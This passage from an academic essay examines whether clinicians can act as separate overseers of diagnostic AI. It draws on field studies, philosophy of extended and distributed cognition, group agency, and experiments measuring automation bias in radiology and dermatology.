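The other case in the article is a laboratory in Estonia that studies rare diseases. Its software searches blood samples for patterns, such as a disease that is more common among people of a certain ethnic background. The staff told van Voorst that AI should never work autonomously and was there to support them, but they trusted every result it gave. When she asked the head of the department whether the algorithm ever made mistakes, the head laughed and said that only humans did. Nobody she met understood how the program worked or knew exactly what data its maker had used. One staff member was surprised to be asked whether somebody should oversee the AI, and wondered how anyone could, since she had no idea what it did.

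The staff were confident in the software because nobody had ever found an error in its results. This is weak support, because the program does a job that no person had done before, and the staff have no results of their own to check it against.

Van Voorst also found that a doctoral student had built the program with money from a pharmaceutical company. The company had asked for an algorithm to detect diseases for which it had medicines or was developing them. The clinicians who now used the program seemed to have forgotten this, or never to have known it.

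The company influences what the program looks for. This does not imply that the findings are false, and van Voorst does not claim that they are. But an overseer could check every finding, correctly confirm that the pattern was in the blood samples, and still learn nothing about the diseases that the company had no reason to pay for. To notice that those diseases are missing, somebody has to ask what the software is for, preferably before the laboratory adopts it.

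It is less certain how far the staff deferred to the program. The laboratory allowed van Voorst into only one brief meeting about its results. Otherwise she relied on interviews, a walk round the offices, and conversation at coffee breaks and birthday parties. This evidence shows that people in the laboratory spoke of the software as infallible and that nobody questioned a result in the meeting she attended, but it does not rule out that somebody tested the results elsewhere. The staff also used the results as starting points for grant applications and further research, and that research might expose a false pattern. Van Voorst concedes that the comparison with the Dutch doctors is not quite fair, because the laboratory's clinicians rarely saw individual patients.

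Even so, she suggests that to some extent they too formed a hybrid with their software, which they described as an extension of their brains. If doctors who dispute the output and doctors who never do are both parts of hybrids, we cannot tell from clinicians' behaviour when a hybrid is present.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) provide better evidence about when clinicians question software in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They spent ten months from January 2019 in a large American teaching hospital, where they observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments that used AI. One looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated the maturity of children's bones from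 hand X-rays.

In all three departments, the radiologist formed a judgement before looking at the software's result. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched, and the software's results never came with an explanation.

The lung radiologists investigated results they had not expected. The software circled an exact place on the scan, so they zoomed in on it, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly is more likely to be a nodule. One radiologist, Dr T, found three circles he had not expected. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his own findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". The radiologists never learned why the software had drawn a circle, but they could establish whether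 there was a nodule inside it without knowing that.

The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the software's marks on their images. Each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes a case, and they knew from years of use that the software marked a lot of harmless tissue. When an area worried them, the absence of a mark did not reassure them. The bone-age radiologists had been keen to use their software but struggled to make sense of its results. They compare a child's X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, but the software gave answers like "11 years 8 months". In one case, a radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the software's estimate was close to 10. She compared the X-ray with the textbook again, saw nothing new and kept her estimate.

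Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things explain the difference between the departments: whether the radiologists thought the software could reduce their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much else they could examine. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, emphasise the last. A CT scan gives a radiologist many ways to test an unexplained mark, whereas a single image of a hand gives almost none. This explains the bone-age department well, but not the breast department, where the radiologists had several views of each breast, earlier images and sometimes an ultrasound scan, and still dismissed the marks. Haste and disappointment with the software probably mattered more there. Because there were only three departments, and they differed in several of these respects at once, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

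A hospital can influence some of the conditions in which its clinicians use an algorithm. Engineers could already map the areas of an X-ray that counted most towards the bone-age software's estimate. Urbanside had not installed that feature, although its radiologists spent a lot of time guessing which bones the software was using.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that clinicians who blindly accept an algorithm's output and those who ignore it are both closer to automation than to collaboration. This seems right about blind acceptance. But a radiologist who ignores the software and reports her own reading has decided as she would have without it, only a little more slowly, so she has not automated anything.

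The software most influenced the radiologists who came closest to what the rules mean by oversight. These were the lung radiologists, who regularly changed their minds after checking a mark. When a technical fault kept the results from loading, one of them messaged the technician, then telephoned, put the case aside for a few minutes and finally, with reluctance, wrote her report without the results. The breast radiologists were much more causally independent of their software, and they may have dismissed correct advice along with the false alarms. Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term patient outcomes, so they could not tell whether either habit led to better diagnoses.

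Urbanside also provides evidence about whether the clinician is a separate decision-maker. Much of what Lebovitz and colleagues report is a comparison between what the radiologist thought and what the software returned, although they start from a theory close to Callon and Law's, in which people and technologies are inseparable and continually produce each other. They could make that comparison because the radiologist had first reached her own estimate, "between 8 and 9". The hospital had installed the bone-age software only in 2018, so it had little time to influence how she read the images. The textbook had certainly influenced that, but she was supposed to oversee the software.

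Wilson and colleagues' vocabulary describes these differences better than the language of hybrids does. They use the word "combination" for a human and machine working together, and they describe each combination by features such as who controls what, how far the tasks overlap and when the advice arrives. Urbanside's radiologists and the Dutch dermatologist differ in the last of these. Wilson and colleagues avoid calling software a "partner" or "teammate", and they attribute agency, intent and accountability only to humans. They stipulate this without arguing for it, so it doesn't refute van Voorst. But a fieldworker could use their terms to record everything she saw without mentioning a joint agent.

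### Predicting violence on a psychiatric ward

*Doubt or punish*, by Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, examines the pilot of an algorithm that predicts violence by patients in two acute psychiatric clinics in the Netherlands. Staff in such clinics sometimes isolate or sedate patients they consider dangerous. As van Voorst summarises the findings, the nurses assessed risk cautiously because they wanted to avoid punishing patients unnecessarily, while the algorithm encouraged staff to act in advance. The nurses responded by trying to bring some doubt back into the scores.

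A nurse and an algorithm may both estimate a 30 per cent chance that a patient will become violent tonight. The nurse may still object to locking him in a room, because seven in ten such patients would not become violent. Their estimates already agree, so a more accurate prediction would not settle the question. Somebody has to decide how much risk justifies isolating a person, and if the clinic always gives the same response to a given score, that decision can be hard to see.

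Van Voorst finds the nurses' resistance hopeful, though she notes that one cannot tell from the article whether it succeeded. She adds that the nurses feed their expertise back into the AI. But doubting a score does not by itself change the program that produced it.

### Does the algorithm learn from the clinician?

Van Voorst presents mutual learning as going beyond Pols, who had described only how the nurses adjusted. She says that the dermatologists' feedback will help to improve the program for future use, so that the AI gradually adjusts, much as the physician does. But she reports no case in which the program's output changed because of this feedback, and she does not explain how a dermatologist's verdict would reach the program or who would retrain it.

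Many diagnostic programs do not learn from clinicians in daily use. Hanhart and Zohar point out that such models are fixed when a regulator clears them and do not learn from the clinician who overrules them. Her objection corrects only that one decision unless somebody has built a way to feed it back. Lebovitz and colleagues report that American rules did not let an approved system "actively learn" and that vendors had to seek approval for updated versions, so the tools they observed did not change during the study. The Dutch mole classifier may have been different, since it came under other rules and van Voorst does not name it. A claim that a particular product learns from its users needs evidence about that product.

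Even when a manufacturer collects clinicians' verdicts, the result may not look much like collaboration. If the company retrains the mole classifier after a year on many thousands of cases, the dermatologist's own verdicts are a tiny part of the data, and the new version goes to doctors who have never met him. If the company has biopsy results, it should use those rather than his opinion to settle which moles were cancerous, and so whether he was right. If he takes a sharper photograph and the score falls, the program has only responded to a new input, as a thermometer does.

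The other half of the claim is more plausible. Van Voorst suggests that a doctor who calls in a patient because of an alarm, and finds him healthy, may trust the AI a little less next time. The dermatologists' wariness about false alarms fits this. So "tinkering" is a good word for what the clinicians do, but not for what a program with fixed parameters does, because the program isn't experimenting to find out what works.

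### How clinicians describe their own role

Clinicians may assume that software learns. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about ARGUS, an algorithm for ruling out coronary artery disease from routine health records. One cardiologist thought that doctors would see after a year how to adjust it, because it was "a learning algorithm". The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, when the participants were not yet using the tool.

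Most of them saw the algorithm as subordinate to the doctor, and ten of the 11 cardiologists thought that the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals between November 2025 and February 2026. Similarly, people in every profession insisted that AI should support clinical judgement and not replace it. A surgeon said of operating, "The moment of decision is mine alone."

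These interviews are weak evidence against the hybrid. Some of the participants in Jordan were imagining future tools, and one general practitioner had never seen AI in a clinic. Abu Assab and colleagues say they report perceptions, not observations of routine use. This distinction matters because staff at the Estonian laboratory also said that the AI was only there to support their work, yet they accepted everything it produced.

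The same caution applies to evidence on the other side. Van Voorst relies on what doctors say when they call a program a colleague, and she opens her article with a cardiologist who describes negotiating with one. The cardiologist could be wrong to think that she negotiates, just as the surgeon in Jordan could be wrong to think that nothing else has a part in the decision. A clinician's account of her role is good evidence of how she sees it and what she expects to answer for, but poor evidence of what influenced her decisions.

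The participants' specific worries are more informative than the general formula. A doctor in his second year of emergency medicine in Jordan compared AI to a "silent supervisor", which nearly reverses the idea of human oversight. Seventeen of the 22 participants there worried that AI would give wrong answers with great confidence. The surgeon explained that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, for instance in a hesitant voice, whereas a program's mistake may not, and a junior may then feel unable to question it. In the Dutch study, one cardiologist thought that strict directives requiring one action for a score above 6 and another for a score below 6 would take away the doctor's freedom to decide. Clinicians expect to stop judging for themselves under these conditions, which an observer on a ward could look for.

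### Intuition before software

Van Voorst concludes that clinicians should keep giving feedback to AI systems and not go along with them automatically. To do this well, she says, they first need to develop their own intuition through experience. The Dutch doctors had done so, but the young doctors in Estonia had started with the software and had never performed the task without it. She adds that where a system is too complex for clinicians to understand, regulations should make clear that they are not its overseers, and someone will have to determine who should oversee it instead.

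This is sensible, but it assumes a competence apart from the tool, as does her remark in the 2024 commentary about the older physician who weighs her own diagnosis against the machine's. A dermatologist can catch the mole classifier's mistakes only if he learned to judge moles from some other source, such as books or mentors.

A doctor's judgement might not stay independent of the AI. Van Voorst notes that disappointments with the AI may affect a doctor's intuition as well as his trust. Ten months at Urbanside were too short to show whether long use makes clinicians' judgements match their software's output, and van Voorst does not report following the same clinicians over years.

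Intuition is probably not enough in any case. Hanhart and Zohar distinguish two questions. A clinician has always had to ask whether she is reasoning correctly about a patient, and now she also has to ask whether a program's output is reliable for that patient. Experience helps with the first question by teaching her where she tends to go wrong. To answer the second, she needs to know how the makers trained the program, where it fails, and how her patient compares with the people in the training data, and she cannot learn this by seeing more patients. The Dutch dermatologists had a little of this knowledge because they knew the results of the pilot studies. That may explain their sixth sense about as well as their years of practice do, especially for the doctor who had graduated only three years before.

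A hospital that acted on both points would have trainees assess moles without the program, then teach them its record of errors before letting them use it. This would train them to be the separate decision-makers whom van Voorst considers unrealistic.

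## Are clinician and algorithm together one decision-maker?

Van Voorst describes a doctor and a program exchanging information until they reach what she calls a saturated result, and concludes that a hybrid unit has made the decision. But two people haggling over a carpet also respond to each other until they agree on a price, and they are still separate decision-makers. Van Voorst therefore needs a rule for when separate things form a single unit. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several, and whether the doctor and program qualify depends on whether the unit is supposed to be a mind, a process or an agent.

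### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that some of a person's thinking can take place outside her head. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently. Their parity principle is that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

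The principle concerns what is active now, and Clark and Chalmers contrast it with theories in which the relevant influences lie far back in a person's history. It therefore bears on single decisions in a way that Simondon's account of how a person comes to be does not. The score on the radiologist's screen might be part of her thinking today, unlike the dead professor who taught her to read scans.

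Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

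Taken alone, the parity principle counts too much as part of a person's thinking. If the radiologist worked out for herself that a nodule had a 3 per cent chance of being cancer, that would certainly be thinking. But it would also be thinking if she worked out for herself what a colleague works out in the next room, and his reasoning does not become hers because she could have done it. Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case a clear one, and these are more useful for judging whether a risk score is part of the radiologist's thinking.

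One such feature is constancy, as Otto rarely acts without his notebook when it is relevant. An algorithm's score can also be constant if the software runs on every chest scan and the radiologist hardly ever reports without it. Occasional gaps don't matter, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower either. A program that a doctor opens only for puzzling patients lacks constancy and is more like a guidebook that Otto consults once.

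Another condition is ready access. A number that appears beside the image meets this condition, but a calculator into which a nurse must type a dozen laboratory values probably doesn't, at least on a busy night.

Otto also automatically endorses what he reads. Rules on human oversight are meant to stop clinicians from treating a score this way. The Dutch dermatologist who zoomed in on the mole when the score was high did not automatically endorse the score, but the staff of the Estonian laboratory apparently did. A clinician in Israel told van Voorst that sometimes "you are not satisfied with what the AI says", while at other times you assume without any doubt that it is correct. That clinician meets the condition only some of the time. Clark and Chalmers allow for such cases, and think the word "belief" applies less clearly as more of the features are missing.

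Software therefore doesn't become part of a clinician's mind, in the extended-mind sense, if she follows the oversight rules, though it comes closer to doing so if she ignores them. So van Voorst can't use the extended mind to argue that separate oversight is impossible. The idea may describe how oversight has failed where clinicians accept every score.

The remaining feature is that Otto consciously accepted each entry in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. A score for today's patient fails this condition, since the software has only just calculated it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the condition is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. But dropping the condition has odd results in medicine. A radiologist who accepted every score would already believe, before she opened a scan, whatever the program had calculated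 about it. If the manufacturer updated the program overnight, her beliefs about the next day's patients would change without her knowing. It seems better to keep the condition, which means a new risk score is not one of the clinician's beliefs until she reads and accepts it.

Even a tool that met every condition would not produce the hybrid that van Voorst describes. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends into the notebook. Otto still decides to go to the museum. Likewise, a radiologist whose mind extended into her software would still make the decision, though she could no longer check the software from outside.

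Ordinary viewing software is a better candidate than the AI classifier for being part of a radiologist's thinking. When the lung radiologists at the American hospital checked the classifier's marks, they altered the image to help them think about it, much as the Tetris players turn the shape. Clark and Chalmers describe such cases as a two-way interaction. The viewing software responds to each movement of the radiologist's hand, whereas the classifier does nothing further once it has marked the image.

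### The pencil and the mathematician

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the idea that the mind extends into the tools it uses. They open "Defending the Bounds of Cognition" (2010) by asking why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and they answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that a thing is part of a process from the fact that it interacts causally with that process. The kidneys could not filter blood if the heart did not pump it, but the heart does not do any filtering.

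Adams and Aizawa also think real cognition involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. The ink in Otto's notebook has no such meaning, and neither does the "3" on the radiologist's screen, which stands for a risk only because engineers and doctors use it that way.

Clark replied in "Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind" (2010) that nobody supposes the pencil thinks, but a single neuron doesn't think either, and it can still be part of a brain that does. He argues that coupling matters because of the role it allows a thing to play. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because its entries guide his actions as stored beliefs would, and merely being connected to him would not be enough. As for conventional meaning, Clark points out that people can picture conventional symbols in their heads while they reason, such as the overlapping circles of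 a logic diagram.

This is a good reply in Otto's case, because the conditions of constancy, access and endorsement require much more than a causal connection. It does not help van Voorst, because her evidence for the hybrid, that doctor and algorithm influence each other and would have decided differently alone, shows only coupling. She would have to add an account of the role the algorithm plays, and if she adopted Clark and Chalmers's account, most of her dermatologists would not meet its conditions.

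### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins treats the whole cockpit as a cognitive system, rather than asking whether a tool belongs to one person's mind. Hutchins is a cognitive scientist and pilot who had observed crews on more than 100 airline flights. As an airliner slows down to land, it must extend surfaces on its wings, called flaps and slats, before it reaches certain speeds, or the wings may stop producing enough lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

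In the jet that Hutchins describes, about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from an instrument, finds the card for that weight in a booklet and props it up where both pilots can see it. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the lowest safe manoeuvring speed with the flaps and slats retracted, and lower speeds for other wing settings. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot sets small pointers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rim of his own airspeed dial. Later, as the needle approaches a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting and the other pilot moves the handle.

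By then, neither pilot needs to keep 227 in his head, and each only has to see that the needle is near the bug. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit now does the remembering, so the bugs do not improve the pilots' own memories. He calls this memory because the system creates a representation, keeps it, and uses it to organise what happens later.

Memory in a hospital is likewise spread across people and equipment. A laboratory measures a patient's blood, software combines the result with his age and history into a score, and the next morning a doctor who has never met him sees it on a screen. In a later article, Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh say that what belongs to a cognitive process depends on how its elements function together, wherever they are. By that test, nearly every tool that carries information about a patient, including a paper chart, is part of the process.

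*Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, by the philosopher Ronald Giere, offers a reason to exclude the light switch from the system. Giere regards a particle accelerator at Indiana University, its detectors and computers, and the people who run them as one cognitive system. Its electricity comes from a power station that burns coal from the western United States, but he denies that the system extends to the mines of Montana, because he counts only things that make a scientifically relevant difference to what comes out. In the reading room, the electricity is the same whether or not the patient has cancer, while the software's score varies with the scan. Giere's criterion therefore excludes the switch and includes the software, a distinction that Callon and Law's account of agency could not make. But it also includes the machine that measures blood sugar, so being part of the system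 cannot be enough to make something a decision-maker.

Hutchins's cockpit also has many checks. Before landing, each pilot compares his speed bugs with the other pilot's and with the card. Either pilot can discover that they have been using the wrong card by comparing the weight printed on it with the weight on the instrument panel. Van Voorst thinks the idea of an overseer assumes two actors who work "detached from each other", the computer first and the human afterwards. The pilots are not detached from each other or from their instruments, but they can still catch mistakes. A radiologist could likewise form one cognitive system with her software and still check its output, provided she had something to compare it with.

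Deciding about a patient also differs from remembering a speed. Once the crew knows the aircraft's weight and has chosen a final flap setting, the card gives them the landing speed. A score of 3 does not determine what to do about a nodule, because one patient may want a follow-up scan for reassurance and another may prefer to avoid more radiation. Hutchins's method can explain how a hospital arrives at the score, but it does not identify who chooses what to do about the nodule.

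### Thinking together, knowing alone

Giere accepts that people and instruments can form a distributed system, but denies that this system is a new agent. He thinks we should not ask which person in a laboratory gathers the data, because the people and instruments gather it together. But *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003) uses the example of the Hubble Space Telescope to argue that the agency in such systems is ordinary human agency, and that we need no distributed mind or consciousness, and no distributed knowledge beyond what a group of people knows collectively.

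Giere also gives the example of a person with a desktop computer. Together they can multiply two ten-digit numbers far faster than the person could alone, but it would be strange to say that the pair regrets forgetting the answer. He treats responsibility similarly in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008). F. Allan Hanson wanted to distribute moral responsibility among people and artefacts, and Giere replies that an object can be causally necessary to an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

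In *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen argues against Giere that no part of a genuinely distributed system can perform the function of the whole, just as no part of a watch can keep time by itself. The Hubble telescope captures light, sends data to Earth and delivers images, and an astronomer turns the images into knowledge. If producing knowledge is the function of the whole and only the astronomer can do it, then one part is performing the function of the whole. It would be at least as plausible to say that there are two systems, an instrument that supplies data and a scientist who knows something as a result. The scientist depends on the instrument, but that is not enough to make them one system.

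If the function of the radiologist and her software is to decide, and only she can decide, Vaesen's argument also implies that they are two systems, as the rules assume. For the two to decide as a single unit, that unit must have some property that she lacks on her own.

Giere can avoid this problem, because a system can have more than one function. The last inspector in a car factory may be the only person who can approve a car, but she does not build it alone. Likewise, the laboratory, the software and the radiologist could produce a diagnosis together while only the radiologist decides whether to accept it. This seems to me the most accurate description of ordinary decision support, because van Voorst is right that the work behind a diagnosis is shared, but a person still makes the decision.

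### Can a doctor and a classifier be a group agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it meets certain conditions. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on both to make the world match what it wants. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves about a table, detects fallen cylinders and sets them upright. Companies, courts and governments can meet the same conditions through their members.

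A group agent can also hold views that most of its members reject. Suppose that a hospital board will approve an operation only if the patient has cancer and is fit enough for surgery. Its three doctors vote as follows:

| | Has cancer? | Fit for surgery? | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

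The majority answers are inconsistent even though each doctor's own answers are consistent. If the board follows the majority on each of the first two questions, it will operate, although two of its three members think it should not. To stay consistent, the board needs a procedure for forming a view of its own, and List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard such a group as an agent in addition to its members.

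A doctor and a classifier have no such procedure. When the radiologist at the American hospital disagreed with her software about a boy's bone age, the pair had two estimates and no view of its own until she signed the report, and the view it then had was hers. The goal of treating the boy correctly was hers or the hospital's, since the classifier does not aim at his health. Of the two, only she could act on the result. The pair meets List and Pettit's conditions only in the sense that she meets them herself, so there is no reason to count her and the program together as a second agent.

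A hospital could change this by adopting a rule, such as recalling every patient whom either the radiologist or the software has flagged. If the software flags a scan that the radiologist has cleared, the hospital recalls the patient against her judgement, so neither she nor the pair decided to recall him. The hospital wrote the rule, keeps the records, pursues aims and can change the rule if too many healthy people are recalled. It meets List and Pettit's conditions much better than the radiologist and her software do. The software may then be part of how a group agent works, but that agent is the hospital. Van Voorst is right that some medical decisions have no individual author, though this was true of hospital boards' decisions long before AI.

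In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List compares AI systems with organisations such as companies, since both can be non-human agents that pursue goals. He tentatively argues that some AI systems could in time qualify as responsible moral agents. His comparison doesn't support treating clinician and algorithm as one decision-maker, because if an AI system is an agent, a doctor who works with it is dealing with a second agent, as she would be with a colleague. The two might form a group agent, but like two doctors, they would need common aims and a way of reaching a joint view.

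### Which tools pass?

The tests give different results for different tools. In the table, "process" means a distributed cognitive process in Hutchins's sense, and the last column shows whether the clinician and tool together make up a new agent.

| Tool | Part of her mind? | Part of the process? | One new agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose list she wrote and always uses | Yes, if she trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook | Yes | No |
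| Software for viewing scans | Part of her thinking, but not a store of beliefs | Yes | No |
| A risk score she checks | No | Yes | No |
| A risk score she always accepts | Close, but she has not endorsed it before | Yes | No |
| An AI summary of her own notes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| A program that refers patients without review | No | Yes | No, though it may be part of how the hospital acts |
| A pump that measures blood sugar and adjusts insulin | Not the clinician's | Yes | No, but it may be a simple agent by itself |

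The AI summary is a doubtful case because the clinician once endorsed the notes but never endorsed the selection from them. Otto would be in a similar position if somebody rewrote his notebook every night and left out whatever seemed unimportant. A conversational system is closer to the Tetris case, because a clinician can ask a question, read the answer and refine the question as her view develops. Clark and Chalmers think that people around a table can extend their thinking into one another's talk in this way. But the clinician can do the same with a colleague on the telephone, and we can still ask which of them made the decision.

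The insulin pump resembles List and Pettit's robot because it represents the patient's blood sugar, has a target and acts to reach it. On Clark and Chalmers's account, a tool becomes part of a person's mind by serving her thinking as reliably as her own memory does. The pump is a poor candidate for part of the clinician's mind because it works towards its target even while she is asleep or treating someone else. The more a program pursues a target without her, the more it looks like something she has to supervise.

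## How much does an algorithm change what clinicians decide?

A clinician can supervise a program only if she can disagree with it. Experiments on causal independence can establish how often the program's output changes her decision and whether the change is an improvement. Most participants have been practising clinicians, but nearly all of them were judging test cases, with no patient waiting for their answer.

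### Influenced or misled?

A program influences a clinician if she decides differently because of it, and misleads her if it turns a right decision into a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes the two. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the answer given by CORA and could keep or change her own. CORA is a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds.

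The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent (95% confidence interval 67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6 per cent (80.0 to 85.2). A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data. The 736 decisions divide as follows:

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

No group of physicians reconsidered their answers without seeing CORA's, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering alone. Even if CORA caused all the changes, it corrected 110 answers and made only 23 correct answers wrong.

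The physicians were worse at telling when CORA was right than these totals suggest. Physicians who were wrong when CORA was right switched to the right answer 64 per cent of the time (110 of 171 cases). Those who were right when CORA was wrong gave up their answer 35 per cent of the time (17 of 48, with an interval from about 22 to 49 per cent). Harm was uncommon largely because CORA was usually right when they disagreed. If the physicians had switched at the same rates with a worse program, one that was right in 48 such disagreements and wrong in 171, they would have corrected about 31 wrong answers and abandoned about 61 right ones.

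The citations let the physicians check CORA's answers somewhat independently. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer itself. In cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported CORA.

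Trusting a supported answer was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. The experiment also doesn't prove that the citations misled physicians, because it didn't randomly assign their opinions of the citations, and a physician who is already partly persuaded may read a source more generously. Still, being able to check a recommendation did not reliably protect these physicians. In 15 cases, they examined the sources and changed a right answer to a wrong one that seemed well supported.

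Researchers can also overestimate how often a program misleads people. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, classified a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This counts a resident as biased even if she would have made the same mistake alone. To know whether the suggestion misled her, the researchers would need an estimate of what she would have said without it.

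### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. To study it in medicine, researchers usually plant errors in the machine's advice and measure how often clinicians adopt them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group did so, according to NEJM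 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given the faulty recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, that group scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

This is good evidence that physicians do worse with faulty advice than with sound advice, even when they have learned to be wary of it. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with faulty ones 73.3, but both groups had advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference is harm. If the physicians would have scored 80 without any AI, the faulty advice lowered their average by about 7 points and the sound advice raised it by about 5. If they would have scored 73 without it, the faulty advice neither helped nor harmed them on average.

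*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an older and larger experiment that includes the missing comparison. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 5.2), while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5).

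The biased model therefore did about four times as much harm as the ordinary model did good. On these figures, a hospital would lose the whole benefit if its program behaved like the biased model for about one patient in five. That rate is high for a whole hospital, but a program might easily reach it for a group of patients poorly represented in its training data.

Half of the participants also saw images meant to explain the model's predictions. With these explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3. The improvement of 2.3 points (the published figures are rounded) had an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped by several points or made things slightly worse. They didn't enable most clinicians to see that something was wrong with the model.

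In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

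The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. These gaps are very large, but the radiologists gave no ratings without a suggestion, so here too each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures to ordinary practice, because the system was simulated. A radiologist who found a real product wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would probably stop relying on it, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did.

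*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested how readers responded to mistakes made by a real AI product. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the 60 cases included 14 cancers that the program had failed to mark. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these without AI and 39 per cent with it. Because the readers had already found many of these cancers without AI, it is much clearer here that the program's failure to mark them misled the readers.

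The same readers did better with AI when the program wrongly marked a healthy breast. They correctly cleared these breasts 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent without AI. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it unaided. In the second round, the program displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers still found anything suspicious. The low scores may have reassured the others, which could be one reason for the overall improvement.

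However, all the readers worked without AI first, so a general reluctance to recall women in the second round could have contributed to both results. Eye tracking gives some evidence that the readers also looked less carefully with AI. On the cancers that the program had missed, their eyes stopped on the image 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The difference is small, and it may be a sign of the same caution or haste rather than its cause.

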